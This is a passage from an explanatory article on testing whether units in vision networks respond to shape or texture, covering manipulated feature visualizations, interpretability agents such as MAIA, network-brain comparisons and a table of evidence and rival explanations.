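The researchers added such circuits for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and replaced each unit's visualization with another unit's. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. A second method needs no classifier because constructed images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. An added unit can therefore stay at zero for every photograph and respond only to a visualization. In one layer of ResNet-50,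 this method gave all 512 units nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people testing an ordinary network need to worry about sabotage, so the check on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. For each class, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that the constructed visualization produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored around 0, which means that the activations for a cat visualization were no more like those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

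The conclusion that visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs is stronger than the evidence, because an image can be unusual in the early layers and still contain the feature that activates the unit. A black silhouette or a drawn curve might also be unusual there, yet drawn curves gave some of the best evidence about curve detectors. Checking the early-layer responses is a good way to find out how unusual an edited picture is, and a tester could do this for silhouettes and texture swaps.

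Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least can't guarantee a useful prediction of its response to any other image, unless the tester already knows a lot about the unit. This holds even for a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels. Its response is highest when pixels with positive weights are as bright as allowed and those with negative weights are as dark as allowed, so the best image reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. Similarly, two dog units could have the same best image even if one responds at half strength to fur alone and the other ignores it. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't establish how often real units behave this way. The researchers recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm a claim, and combining them with real photographs. They add that photographs aren't a complete safeguard either,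 since someone with access to the network can also manipulate which ones activate a unit most.

### Agents that run the image edits

Testing thousands of units by hand is slow, so researchers have used AI agents to do it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, MAIA, which ran on GPT-4V, a vision-language model that OpenAI has since replaced. MAIA can look up the photographs that most strongly activate a unit, generate new pictures from a text description, edit them, and measure the unit's activation. It proposes an explanation, chooses an edit to test it, and revises the explanation based on the result.

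To check the descriptions against a known answer, the researchers built artificial units that respond to a specified concept, sometimes only in a specified context. Human judges compared descriptions from two sources and picked the one that better matched the true rule. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by human experts about half the time, and to those from MILAN about three quarters of the time. MILAN is an earlier method that describes a unit from the images that activate it most, without running experiments. For real units, the researchers generated new pictures from each description and checked whether they activated the unit. MAIA's descriptions again did better than MILAN's, and often about as well as the experts'.

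These scores compare descriptions with each other but don't measure how often a description is right. The test on real units is also weak at telling shape from texture. If a unit responds to fur and the agent describes it as a dog detector, the wrong description will pass, because nearly every picture generated from the word "dog" will contain fur and activate the unit. The researchers acknowledge that MAIA sometimes looks for evidence that confirms its first idea and draws conclusions from too few pictures.

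*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), by Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, describes a later agent that tests whether whole models rely on particular visual attributes. The agent checks whether its explanation predicts the model's behaviour, and runs another round of experiments if it doesn't. These extra rounds consistently improved its answers on 130 models built to depend on 18 kinds of known attributes. The *AnyBottle* agent, which has a built-in check for materials such as fur, is even newer.

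An agent's edits need the same checks as anyone else's. An image editor used to replace a dog's fur with brick may also straighten its back or move its ears, and the agent may not notice. Anyone who uses the agent's description of a neuron should look at the edited pictures, measure how much the outline changed, and test the description on pictures the agent didn't make.

### Resemblance to a brain neuron

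Researchers sometimes argue that a unit encodes shape because it responds like a neuron in the brain's object-recognition areas. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) challenges the assumption behind this argument. It attributes the match between networks and brains to shared texture-like representations, not overall form. Many researchers have taken networks' success at predicting brain responses as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects in similar ways, but making a network better at recognising objects doesn't reliably improve those predictions.

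Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They used EEG to record electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people viewing 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object without its background, and a synthetic picture with only the photograph's texture. Each picture appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time. Five networks, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, processed the same pictures.

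For both people and networks, the researchers listed how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed, as Jarvers and Neumann did for network layers. They then tested how well the networks' lists predicted the people's. All five networks predicted best when people and networks both saw the texture pictures. When people saw the original photographs, the networks' responses to those photographs predicted the EEG only marginally better than their responses to the texture versions, in which no object is recognisable.

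"Texture" here means only the statistics that the program matched, which came from the first layer of VGG-19, where each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels. The synthetic pictures therefore keep a photograph's colours and very fine contrasts but not patterns as large as a tuft of fur. People and networks may match simply because both respond to colour and contrast. EEG also adds up the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so it could miss a few that respond to overall form. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment*, a 2025 preprint based on 82,160 EEG trials from ten people, instead attributes the match mainly to separating objects from their surroundings, which can use texture but also needs boundaries.

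Recordings from single neurons also show that a network unit's resemblance to a neuron is poor evidence that the unit responds to overall form. In Wang and Ponce's experiments, neurons in V1 and V4 aligned more with the image generator geared to texture than with the one geared to objects. Many neurons in posterior inferotemporal cortex responded equally well to the best pictures from both generators. The researchers conclude that these neurons respond to local motifs that both kinds of picture can contain, rather than matching templates of whole objects. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports clustering by texture, so a unit could also closely match an inferotemporal neuron because both respond to a texture such as fur.

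How much a similarity between a network unit and a neuron proves depends on the pictures used. Suppose both give responses of 8, 7, 2 and 1 to photographs of a dog, a cat, a car and a bottle. Their responses correlate perfectly, but both are strongest for the two furry animals, so the unit and the neuron may share a preference for fur, animal outlines or rounded heads. The comparison of AlexNet with V4 by Pospisil and colleagues is stronger evidence for shape because the drawn shapes had no texture that both could respond to. Even so, the match was only in responses to curvature at one place on a shape's boundary.

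A harder test is to use the network to control the neuron. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. When researchers used each model to construct series of images meant to control a neuron's firing precisely, and showed them to monkeys during recording, the models no longer performed alike. To test a claim about shape in the same way, a tester could construct a series in which only the outline changes, use the unit's activation to predict the neuron's response at each step, and check the predictions in the animal.

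### Judging a published claim

The table lists common kinds of evidence for claims about a unit. Each row gives the strongest claim the evidence supports by itself, another explanation that fits the same result, and a test that would distinguish between them.

| Observed pattern | Conclusion it allows | Rival explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top photographs all show dogs | Something common in dog photographs activates the unit | Fur, a muzzle or a lawn is enough | Edit one property at a time |
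| The unit responds to a dog silhouette | It doesn't need fur or inner detail for this dog | Any dark patch of that size activates it | Show a shapeless blob with the same area and tone |
| The unit ignores a dog silhouette | Something in the photograph is missing or has changed | The picture is too unfamiliar, or the unit needs the eyes | Remove detail in stages |
| The response survives several texture swaps | No single texture is necessary | One ear is enough | Show each part alone, then rearrange the parts |
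| Shape has a large share of the variance | Shape mattered more than texture in these pictures | The shapes differed more than the textures did | Draw new shapes and textures at random, and test other units |
| The unit fits a model of shape tuning well | Its responses follow the model for these shapes | Random weights produce equally good fits | Compare it with the best units in untrained copies |
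| Removing the unit lowers accuracy on dogs | The network uses the unit for dogs | It uses the unit's response to fur | Exchange activations between pictures that differ only in outline |
| Removing the unit changes nothing | The network can manage without this unit | Another unit carries the same information | Remove both, and exchange activations in both directions |
| A constructed image shows a dog's outline | An image with that outline can activate the unit strongly | Photographs activate it through something else | Edit the outline in real photographs |
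| An AI agent describes the unit as a dog detector | The description fits the pictures the agent tried | Those dogs all had fur | Test furless dogs and furry cushions that the agent didn't make |
| The unit responds like a neuron in the inferotemporal cortex | The two respond similarly to these pictures | Both respond to texture | Show both the same grid of shapes and textures |
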